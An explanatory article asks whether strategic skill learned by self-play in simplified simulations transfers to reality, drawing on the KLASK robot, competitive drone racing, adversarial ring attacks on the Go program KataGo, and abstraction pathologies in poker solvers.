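# Can self-play in a simplified simulation transfer strategic skill to the real world?

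## What self-play learns and what a simplified simulation leaves out

Self-play trains an artificial agent by having it play against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to favor the actions that earned more. Because the agent is its own opponent, developers do not have to collect records of expert play or program an opponent by hand. Arthur Samuel's checkers programs used self-play in the 1950s. Later systems that used it include TD-Gammon for backgammon, AlphaZero for chess, shogi and Go, and, in video games, OpenAI Five for Dota 2 and AlphaStar for StarCraft II.

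Those programs went on to play the game they had practised. A robot or a car usually cannot practise where it will work, because trial and error takes millions of attempts and many of them end in a crash. Engineers therefore train it in a simplified simulation, which omits or coarsens much of the real setting, and then move the agent to the real world. Strategic skill might transfer well, since a good plan does not depend on every detail of the world. But the agent may instead have learned tricks that work only in the simulator, against opponents with exactly the same habits as its own.

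The tabletop game KLASK shows how hard it can be to tell whether strategic skill has transferred. Each player moves a magnet beneath a small board to drag a striker across the top, and tries to knock a ball into the other player's goal. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) built a motorised table and trained a program in simulation by having it play against earlier versions of itself. They modelled the board with simple shapes and left out the magnetic obstacles of the commercial game. At first the program failed immediately on the real table, because the simulated motors could carry out commands that the real ones could not. The team then recorded less than half an hour of real motor responses and added a small neural network to the simulator to reproduce them. After this the program worked on the real table with no further training there, which researchers call zero-shot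 transfer. It switched between attack and defence by itself and used the walls for defensive bank shots, but it lost nine games out of ten to a recreational human player. The team reports that it often chose the right movement but that the striker then missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres.

Strategic skill is choosing well given what others may do, while motor skill is carrying out the choice with a body. The team judged that strategy transferred better than aim, though ten games against one person are weak evidence for either. Strategy also depends partly on motor skill, because a good choice of shot has to account for how precisely the player can carry it out. The striker lags the magnet under the board by about 0.4 centimetres during changes of direction, and a shot that is right for a precise striker can be wrong for a less precise one.

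### The training loop

A self-play run starts with a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network, and at first it acts more or less at random. The training program has it play both sides of a game to the end, then scores the result, for example +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to good scores more likely. The adjusted policy plays both sides of the next game.

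*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this loop and identifies two design choices: which policies to store, and how to pick the next opponent from them.

An agent can improve through self-play without a teacher because its opponent, a copy of itself, is always about as strong as it is. A beginner who played only masters would lose every game, so the score would never show which moves were less bad than others. Against a copy, games stay close, and a small improvement changes the result. The opponent then receives the same improvement, which makes the next game a little harder. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a curriculum that evolves automatically, from random play to skilled behaviour. The curriculum is limited,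 however, to what some version of the agent happened to try.

In the simplest variant of self-play, the learner always plays against the latest copy of itself. This works when strength is transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. A learner that faces a rock-playing copy of itself switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and each version beats the one before without being any better overall. Hernandez and colleagues saw such cycles during training under several versions of self-play, so the problem extends beyond the simplest one.

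The usual remedy is fictitious self-play, which keeps a pool of the agent's earlier versions and trains the learner against all of them, so it loses games if it forgets how to beat an old one. The learner gains little from playing many of these versions because they are too weak, so designers often favour the harder ones. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each stored opponent a weight of (1 − x)², where x is the learner's score against it, from 0 to 1. If the learner scores 0.9 against an opponent, that opponent's weight is 0.01; if it scores 0.1, the weight is 0.81. They use these weights to choose the opponent in half of the training games and use the newest opponent in the other half.

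A league also includes agents with different training histories. Some leagues include "exploiters", which are trained only to beat the main agent. The aim is for the pool to include behaviour that the main agent would never have produced on its own, but this takes much more computing.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Game theory defines precisely what this loop is looking for. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought in the model that most of the field now uses. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule giving the probability of the next state from the current state and all players' actions, and a reward for each player. In many games, and with any real sensor, players see only part of the state and must act on what they see.

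A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given, fixed opponent strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the first player's expected result at equilibrium is the value of the game, v. The second player cannot gain by leaving the equilibrium, so the first player cannot lose by it. The first player's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees an expected result of at least v against any opponent, including one that nobody imagined during training. A self-play agent that has reached equilibrium can secure this result without knowing whom it will meet.

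Equilibrium play guarantees only a minimum expected result. It doesn't specifically target a weak opponent's mistakes, but in complicated games people stray so far from equilibrium that equilibrium play is often enough to beat them.

Real agents only approach equilibrium, and exploitability measures the remaining distance. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it, for a strategy $\sigma_1$ of the first player, as

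$$\epsilon_1(\sigma_1)=\max_{\sigma_2}u_2(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)-v_2,$$

where $u_2$ is the second player's expected payoff and $v_2$ is the second player's payoff at equilibrium. In words, it is how much a best-responding opponent can win beyond the value of the game. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1 per round, because the opponent can always play paper. A win rate against a fixed set of rivals is a poor substitute. As *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) explains, such a test can reward a brittle agent that feeds on the quirks of those particular rivals while it stays open to attack itself.

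Computing an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, which is infeasible for large games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, instead trained an attacker by search and reinforcement learning, and it learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent. Such an attack can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that there is none, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

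The guarantee disappears once the players share interests. MacQueen and Wright (2023) show this in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* with a game in which two players each choose a or b, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Matching on either choice is an equilibrium, so one self-play run may settle on a and another on b. Each resulting agent earns 1 with copies of itself, but the two earn 0 when paired with each other. MacQueen and Wright define an agent's vulnerability as its expected score with its training partners minus its score with the worst partners in the set it might meet. In this game the vulnerability is 1, the full payoff.

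Even in pure competition, self-play with more than two players can teach a strategy that loses to strangers. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a vote among three players, who each pick 0 or 1. If all agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third player loses 1. Everyone picking 0 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone loses 1. But the definition of equilibrium only considers one player switching at a time, and two players who switch together gain 1/2 each while the third loses 1. An agent that learned "always 0" by playing copies of itself therefore loses every round to two strangers who learned "always 1".

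Even without a guarantee, self-play programs have beaten professionals at poker with more than two players. MacQueen and Wright suggest a reason, based on experiments with Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. The strategies that self-play reaches there behave almost as if the game were a set of separate two-player contests. Someone would still have to show that each new setting has this structure. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) points out that two-sided zero-sum conflict is rare outside games.

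### One wrong payoff

Even where the guarantee holds, it holds only for the game in the simulator. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this game is solved by a method that keeps old strategies and re-solves the game among them. The method starts with rock, adds paper as the best response to rock, then adds scissors as the best response to paper. Once it has all three, it settles on playing each a third of the time, and no opponent can win against that mixture on average.

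Now suppose that in reality a win with rock pays 2, and the loser pays the 2. The simulation was right about everything else. The real payoffs to the agent are:

| Agent plays | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −2 | 1 | 0 |

If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the agent earns on average 2s − p from rock, r − s from paper and p − 2r from scissors. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and at the new equilibrium all three payoffs must equal 0. That gives r = s and p = 2r, so the equilibrium strategy is rock 1/4, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. Although rock has become more valuable, the equilibrium strategy uses it less because players must now guard against it with paper. An agent that adjusted its old strategy by playing more rock would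 therefore move away from the equilibrium.

Against an opponent who always plays rock, the old mixture loses an average of 1/3 per round, since (0 + 1 − 2)/3 = −1/3. No other opponent does better against it, so its exploitability is also 1/3. The loss equals the error in the payoff, 1, times the share of rounds in which the error affects the result, 1/3. Poker researchers have proved related error bounds.

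The flaw is easy to miss. The old mixture still breaks even against a copy of itself, against the true equilibrium strategy, and against an opponent who always plays paper. It wins 1/3 per round against an opponent who always plays scissors and loses 1/3 per round to one who always plays rock, so its average result against the three fixed opponents is exactly 0. A tester would need to check the result against the rock player in particular to notice the flaw.

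### Physics, opponents and incentives

A simulation modeled as a Markov game can differ from reality in how actions change the state, what the other players do, and what the rewards are.

The physics gap is the difference between simulated and real bodies, sensors, delays and forces. It stopped the KLASK robot until the team fitted the simulator to the robot's motors, which engineers call system identification. The main alternative, domain randomization, varies the simulated physics during training so that the policy works under a range of conditions. The gap can remain after training appears to have succeeded. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compared the same drone-racing policies in simulation and on real tracks, and reported collisions only in the real flights.

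Pasumarti and colleagues also encountered the opponent gap, the difference between the copies an agent trained with and the players it later meets. They raced their best policy on real drones against a weaker one that lost to every other rival. All three races ended in draws. The better drone crashed once at the start and twice while it had a clear lead, because the weaker drone flew in ways the better one had never seen in training. A collision can ruin both sides, so a race like this is not zero-sum and no equilibrium guarantee covers it.

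Agents that train together can also come to rely on each other. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four simulated drones together. The drones avoided one another almost perfectly by taking complementary lines round the track, but when each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average.

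The incentive gap is the difference between the rules and rewards in the simulation and what counts in reality. In the drone-catching game of Gavin and Bronz, the fleeing drone soon learned to stay close to the arena walls, where its pursuers would not follow. The designers added a penalty to keep it near the middle, but an actual intruder would face no such penalty. The choice of the best agent can also depend on the scoring. Geles and colleagues found that policies trained to fly alone won the largest share of first places in simulated four-drone races but crashed far more than the rest. They may be the best choice if only first place counts, but the league-trained policy is better if finishing counts.

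These gaps often occur together, which makes failures hard to diagnose. When the KLASK robot lost to a person, it was dealing with both real motors and an unfamiliar opponent. Its missed shots suggest that physics was a problem, but the ten games don't show how well it would have done against that person if its aim had been perfect. Researchers could test the two gaps separately by having the person play in the simulator, or by having the robot play a copy of itself on the real table.

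### What counts as evidence of transfer

Testing in the training simulator takes few resources, even at a very large scale. Gavin and Bronz ran 10,000 episodes for each pairing of strategies, in the same kind of arena the drones had trained in, with no obstacles and with every drone's position known exactly. They call these strong assumptions. Such a test can show that the agent learned something, and with unfamiliar opponents it can expose part of the opponent gap. But it cannot detect simulator errors that are present in both training and testing.

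Testing a policy in another simulator or against recorded data exposes it to some facts that the training simulation left out. Cornelisse and colleagues trained driving policies by self-play, then tested them among replayed recordings of human traffic. Policies trained without any human data collided in 1.0 per cent of test scenarios when all the other road users were copies of the policy, and in 2.7 per cent when the others followed the recordings. This is direct evidence of an opponent gap, but the recorded drivers cannot react, so they will run into the back of a car that stops where the original car did not. The team therefore also counts only the collisions that were the policy's own fault, which gives a rate of 2.1 per cent.

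Only tests in the physical world or with live people include real hardware or real human reactions, and these tests have fewer trials. Geles and colleagues could run 64,000 four-drone races in simulation. On the real track, four of their drones completed 91 per cent of the distance on average over three races against each other, and three of them completed 92 per cent over four races against a five-time Swiss champion. Both results are close to the roughly 90 per cent that the policy completed in simulation against three copies of itself. The real track was also easier than flying outdoors would be, because a motion-capture system gave each autonomous drone its own position and those of its rivals.

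## Go: the same game against an unfamiliar opponent

Go has the same rules and the same winning condition on a computer as on a wooden board. When a program that learned Go by self-play leaves training, only the opponent changes, so Go isolates the effect of an unfamiliar opponent.

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

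Most of the evidence comes from KataGo, a free program that learned by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search through possible continuations, examining roughly one position per "visit". In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated that the network alone plays like a weak professional and that KataGo is better than any human beyond 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they put its Elo rating, which is calculated from game results, more than 600 points above the best human's. A player rated 600 points below an opponent should win about 3 games in 100.

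### Training an attacker against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze a KataGo network from 2022 and trained a smaller network to beat it. The attacker played against KataGo instead of a copy of itself and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This only requires running the network on chosen positions, which anyone with a copy of the program can do.

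The team started the attacker against early, weak versions of KataGo so it would not lose every game. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it to a stronger version, and later to versions with more search.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and KataGo without search would pass while stray enemy stones still stopped its territory from counting under the scoring rules it had trained with. The attacker won 99.9 per cent of these games after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attack stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 visits per move, and a hand-written rule against early passing blocked it completely.

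The team then attacked the patched program and this time found a weakness that search did not remove. The attacker builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills its remaining liberties and captures all of it. For most of this time, KataGo could save the ring with moves that someone who has played for a few months might find. Yet its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

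The attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search and 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move. It still won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, though these two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The team also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each with a billion. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

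The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about novice level. A novice can therefore beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats any novice. Researchers had expected such cycles, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, to be rare at this level of skill.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues next tried the attacker on two other self-play programs without training it further. It won 6.1 per cent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies.

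Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several more programs. People can evidently learn the attack as a general pattern, without memorizing an exact sequence of moves.

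### Why self-play left the hole open

Rings are rare in normal play. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network adds up a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. On a ring, it may not detect that the information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

Self-play is poorly suited to correcting this error. Both players are copies with the same wrong estimate, so when a ring does appear, neither has a reason to attack it. The ring survives, which seems to confirm that it was safe. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that playing only an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. It names self-play as a likely cause but does not prove it. FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, acknowledges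 in *Beyond the Board* that the cause may lie in the strategic dynamics of Go itself. One test would be to train an equally strong program without self-play and attack it in the same way.

The networks that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch developed the weakness early in training, and it showed no sign of shrinking with more self-play. As the networks became stronger at ordinary Go, they also became more vulnerable to the original attacker.

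Average strength and worst-case strength can move in opposite directions because they measure different things. Suppose that an agent meets opponent $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its games and wins a fraction $w_i$ of them. Then

$$\text{average strength}=\sum_i p_i w_i,\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_i w_i.$$

If the ring attacker is the opponent in one game out of a thousand, it can lower the average win rate by at most 0.001, even if it always wins. A rating earned against other strong players is a similar average, taken over opponents who rarely build rings.

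Exploitability is the most an opponent can win against a player, on average, beyond the value of the game. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 0. An attacker that wins 97.3 per cent of its games then earns an average of 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 per game. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was therefore at least 0.946, close to the exploitability of 1 for a player who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

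### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began to repair KataGo by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from ring positions he had picked by hand, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. Within months the original attacker almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

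Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of the repaired KataGo and tested two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step, and Wu had suggested that this might explain KataGo's trouble with rings.

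New attackers beat all three defences:

| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defended program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-picked positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
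| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from outside the series | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The 91 per cent came from a new trick that does not involve rings. KataGo offers two stones for capture when it should not, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from taking one back. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. All the other attackers in the table used rings of different shapes and sizes. A human player would see these as the same problem and solve it by capturing the small group inside the ring in time. The defended networks learned to handle the rings they had seen but did not reliably handle new ones.

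The transformer result is weaker evidence that the attack is easy, because the attacker used more than four times as much computing as the program it beat. But it does show that convolutional networks are not the only cause. The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, also won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. In one position on a small board, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 80 per cent although Black was winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent.

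The defences did make attacks harder. The win rate of the attacker from outside the nine-round series fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took less computing than attacking, with the attackers using 18 times as much as the defender over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. They also suggest training against more varied opponents.

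### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's public training run was still going in 2025, so later networks may resist attacks better. Finding attacks may also come to take less computing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations in which an agent fails, without the need to train an attacker. If a method like this worked for Go, it would speed up the step that took most of the computing in the nine rounds.

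The most public recent test of KataGo's ordinary strength was a three-game match in July 2026 against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 18 points. He chose this handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin lost the first game. He won the second by 4.5 points after cutting a large white group in two, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reported that he won the third by 11.5 points with careful territorial play, but was still not confident that he could consistently beat KataGo with two stones.

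Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they are consistent with KataGo still being stronger than any human in an even game. The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to win, whereas Pelrine, who knew about the rings, had given a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and won. The two faced different versions of the program, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is still far too large for a single scale of strength to explain.

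### Neutral and hostile settings

The attacks matter little if opponents are just trying to play well. People had used KataGo since 2019 to play against and to analyse games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring weakness before their attacker found it. For these uses, the skill learned in self-play transfers almost completely, and KataGo's average strength is a reasonable guide to how it will perform.

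Even a neutral opponent can expose a weakness by accident. When the professional Ryan Li played two games against the transformer program, he opened the first with the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult sequence of corner moves. The program misplayed it and lost. It won the second game, in which Li agreed to avoid that opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness until its developers added Flying Dagger positions to the training by hand.

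In a hostile setting, opponents choose the situations that the agent handles worst, so its average record is a poor guide to how it will perform. Only the first attacker has to find a weakness, because others can reuse the attack on every copy of the program for as long as it stays unchanged. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while attackers are still probing it, though they did not test this.

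Later attackers may not need access to the network either. Pelrine studied the game records of the attacker that had beaten the May 2024 KataGo, then tried its method by hand on the December 2023 version. He won on his third attempt, although the program searched 4,096 visits per move and had already been trained against rings for a year.

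## Poker: solving a smaller game to play the full one

For years, the developers of the best poker programs designed a smaller game that resembled poker, solved it with a method much like self-play, and used the solution to play the full game. Researchers call the smaller game an abstraction. A Go program, by contrast, trains on the game it will later play. The poker developers knew the rules of the full game exactly, so the errors came from simplifications they had chosen. In miniature versions of poker, a computer can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against the transferred strategy, which nobody can do for a robot.

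### Shrinking the game

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards, and five public cards appear in stages. In each of the four betting rounds, players may bet any number of their remaining chips. A player who folds gives up the pot. If nobody folds, the stronger hand wins it. Before the deal, one player pays a fixed sum called the big blind and the other pays half as much. Researchers measure winnings in big blinds per hand.

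The version of no-limit hold'em that programs play in their annual competition has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, according to *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016). Limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of every bet, has about 10<sup>14</sup>. A program called Cepheus essentially solved the limit game in 2015, but it took more than 900 processor-years and 11 terabytes of storage. The no-limit game is far too large for that approach, so developers shrink it in two ways.

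Card abstraction sorts hands of similar strength into groups, usually called buckets, and the program plays every hand in a bucket the same way. It might treat a pair of aces and a pair of kings as one hand. Bet abstraction limits bets to a few sizes, such as certain fractions of the pot, the full pot, or all remaining chips.

An algorithm called counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, then solves the smaller game. It starts with arbitrary strategies for both players and improves them over many rounds. In each round, it works out what every action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy. The regret for an action is the amount by which that action would have beaten the player's current strategy. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, write the regret in round $t$ as

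$$r^t(I,a)=v^t(I,a)-v^t(I),$$

where $I$ is everything the player can see, $a$ is an action and $v$ is a "counterfactual" value. To calculate $v$, the algorithm weights each hidden hand by how likely the cards and the opponent's choices are to lead to this point, as if the player had been trying to get there. It adds up the regrets over all rounds so far into a total $R(I,a)$, then plays each action in proportion to its total, ignoring negative ones:

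$$\sigma(I,a)=\frac{\max(R(I,a),0)}{\sum_{b}\max(R(I,b),0)}.$$

If the totals are −4 for folding, 3 for calling (matching the opponent's bet) and 1 for raising, the player next calls three times in four, raises once in four and never folds. The opponent updates its strategy by the same rule, so both sides improve together, as in self-play. The latest strategies may cycle, like those of the learner in rock-paper-scissors, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average of all the strategies so far approaches an equilibrium.

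This equilibrium is for the smaller game, so the program has to translate real hands and bets into that game's terms. For cards, it looks up the bucket that contains its hand. Bets are harder, because a real opponent can choose a size that the smaller game does not contain. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) describes a rule from a 2007 competition program, which replaced such a bet with the nearest known size, measured by ratio. If the program knows bets of 100 and 400 chips and the opponent bets 190, it treats the bet as 100, because 190/100 (1.9) is smaller than 400/190 (about 2.1). From then on, it plays as if the opponent had put in 90 fewer chips.

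### A finer model can give a worse strategy

Developers assumed that a larger and more detailed abstraction would produce a stronger program. Competition results seemed to support this, because the team that solved the largest abstraction usually won. Waugh and colleagues tested the assumption in limit Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

Leduc has six cards: two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player pays one chip to enter and receives one private card. After a round of betting, one public card is dealt and a second round begins. A player whose card matches the public card wins, and otherwise the higher private card wins. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second.

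The team varied which cards each side could tell apart in the simulation. In the setting "JQ.K", a player can tell a king from the other cards but cannot tell a jack from a queen. In "J.Q.K", the player knows its own card. In all the simplified settings, a player sees only whether the public card matches its own, whereas "everything" means full information. The team solved each version, then calculated how much a best-responding opponent with full information would win against the first player's strategy. The figures are losses per hand in the full game, measured in millibets (thousandths of a two-chip bet). Rows show the player's setting, and columns show the simulated opponent's. A dash marks a pairing the team did not report.

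| Player can distinguish | Opponent: everything | Opponent: J.Q.K | Opponent: JQ.K | Opponent: J.QK | Opponent: JQK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.0 | 491.0 | 348.9 | 345.7 | 459.5 |
| J.Q.K | 55.2 | 359.9 | 401.3 | – | – |
| JQ.K | 69.0 | 274.1 | 272.2 | – | – |
| J.QK | 126.3 | – | – | 440.6 | – |
| JQK | 219.3 | – | – | – | 755.8 |

When neither side could tell a jack from a queen, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 272.2 millibets. Giving the player full information while leaving the opponent unchanged raised this to 348.9, and letting both sides recognize all three of their own cards raised it to 359.9. Both changes made the simulation more accurate but the strategy worse. For scale, a player who gave up the one-chip entry fee every hand would lose 500 millibets per hand, less than the worst strategy in the table.

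The cause is the opponent gap. A player with full information who trains against an opponent that confuses jacks with queens learns some tactics that fail against a real opponent, who can tell the cards apart. Another player trained against a fully informed opponent but did not know its own card until the public card appeared. It reached 219.3, which is better than any player with full information who trained against a simplified opponent.

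Waugh and colleagues show the mechanism in a game with a single move. One player picks row A or B, the other picks column a, b, c or d, and the number is what the row player wins from the column player:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player picks B with probability $p$, their average payoff is 8 − 3p against column c and 6p against column d. These are equal at p = 8/9, the equilibrium of the full game, which guarantees the row player an average of at least 5.33 against any column.

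Now suppose the simulation contains only row B and column c. The row player learns to play B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If the designers add row A, the player switches to it, because A earns 8 against c. But a real opponent answers A with d, and the row player gets 0. Row A is an option in the full game, and adding it did harm only because the simulation lacked column d.

Modelling the opponent in more detail can also make the resulting strategy worse. If the simulated opponent has only columns a and b, the row player earns 7 with any $p$ of at least 5/8, and each of these strategies guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding column c, which is also part of the full game, leaves a single equilibrium at $p$ = 6/11. The row player now plays A more often to protect against c, but guarantees only 6 × 6/11, or about 3.27, in the full game because d punishes A even more.

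A simplified game can have many equilibria, as the version with columns a and b does, so the solver might have picked bad ones in Leduc. Waugh and colleagues checked this by calculating the least exploitable equilibrium of each version. For the fully informed player against the JQ.K opponent, that equilibrium's exploitability was 290.3, still worse than 272.2. The solver's choice of equilibrium therefore explains only part of the increase. Finding the best equilibrium also requires a full model of the opponent, so this method doesn't help in a game too large to model fully.

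### When refinement is safe

Waugh and colleagues also prove that adding detail about the player never hurts if the simulation leaves the opponent unsimplified. Let $S_{\text{coarse}}$ be the strategies available to the player in a rough model and $S_{\text{fine}}$ those in a more detailed one. The player can still use every strategy from the rough model in the detailed one, so $S_{\text{fine}}$ contains all of $S_{\text{coarse}}$. Let $\Sigma_2$ be all the strategies of the real opponent, $u_1$ the player's average winnings, and $v$ the value of the full game.

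In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is one with the best worst case. The simulated opponent here can do everything that the real one can, so the worst case in the simulation is the same as the worst case in the full game, which is $v$ minus the exploitability $\epsilon$. This gives

$$v-\epsilon_{\text{fine}}=\max_{\sigma_1\in S_{\text{fine}}}\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\;\ge\;\max_{\sigma_1\in S_{\text{coarse}}}\min_{\sigma_2\in\Sigma_2}u_1(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)=v-\epsilon_{\text{coarse}}.$$

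The inequality holds because adding items to a list can't make its best item worse, so $\epsilon_{\text{fine}}\le\epsilon_{\text{coarse}}$. The first equality fails if the player prepares against a simulated opponent that is weaker than the real one. In the Leduc table, the column where the simulated opponent sees everything follows the order that the theorem requires.

The team found the same pattern with bets in a no-limit version of Leduc with 12 bet sizes. A player that could only bet all its chips, trained against an opponent with all 12 sizes, had an exploitability of 5.7 thousandths of a chip per hand. The figure was 247.7 for a player with all 12 sizes trained against an opponent that could only bet all its chips. Simplifying the player weakened it very little here, far less than simplifying the opponent did. But a large game is usually still too large to solve when only one side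 is simplified, so developers of full-scale programs could not rely on the theorem.

### How much can a small error cost?

For a single agent in a fixed environment, reinforcement learning has a standard answer called the simulation lemma. Suppose that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and that a reward $n$ steps ahead counts for $g^n$, where the discount $g$ is slightly below 1. The largest possible total is then 1/(1 − g). Let $e_r$ be the largest error in the simulator's rewards, and $e_p$ the largest error in the probability that it gives to any set of next states. For a fixed policy, the lemma says that

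$$|V_{\text{real}}-V_{\text{sim}}|\le\frac{e_r}{1-g}+\frac{g\,e_p}{(1-g)^2},$$

where $V$ is the policy's expected total reward.

If g = 0.99, the largest possible total reward is 100. Suppose the transition error is 0.01 and there is no reward error. A wrong next state can lose at most all the future reward, so each step adds at most 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 to the error. The discount weights across all steps add up to 100, so the bound is 99 out of a possible 100, and a simulator error of one percentage point leaves almost nothing guaranteed.

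The bound is pessimistic, but actual losses can also be large. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a machine that earns 1 point per step and never breaks in the simulator is worth 100 points there. If the real machine has a 1 per cent chance of breaking for good at each step, it is worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.

The lemma counts other players as part of the environment. If they behave as they did in the simulator, they add nothing to $e_p$. A real opponent who plays differently can push $e_p$ close to 1. The bound is then useless because it far exceeds the largest possible reward, so games need a different kind of result.

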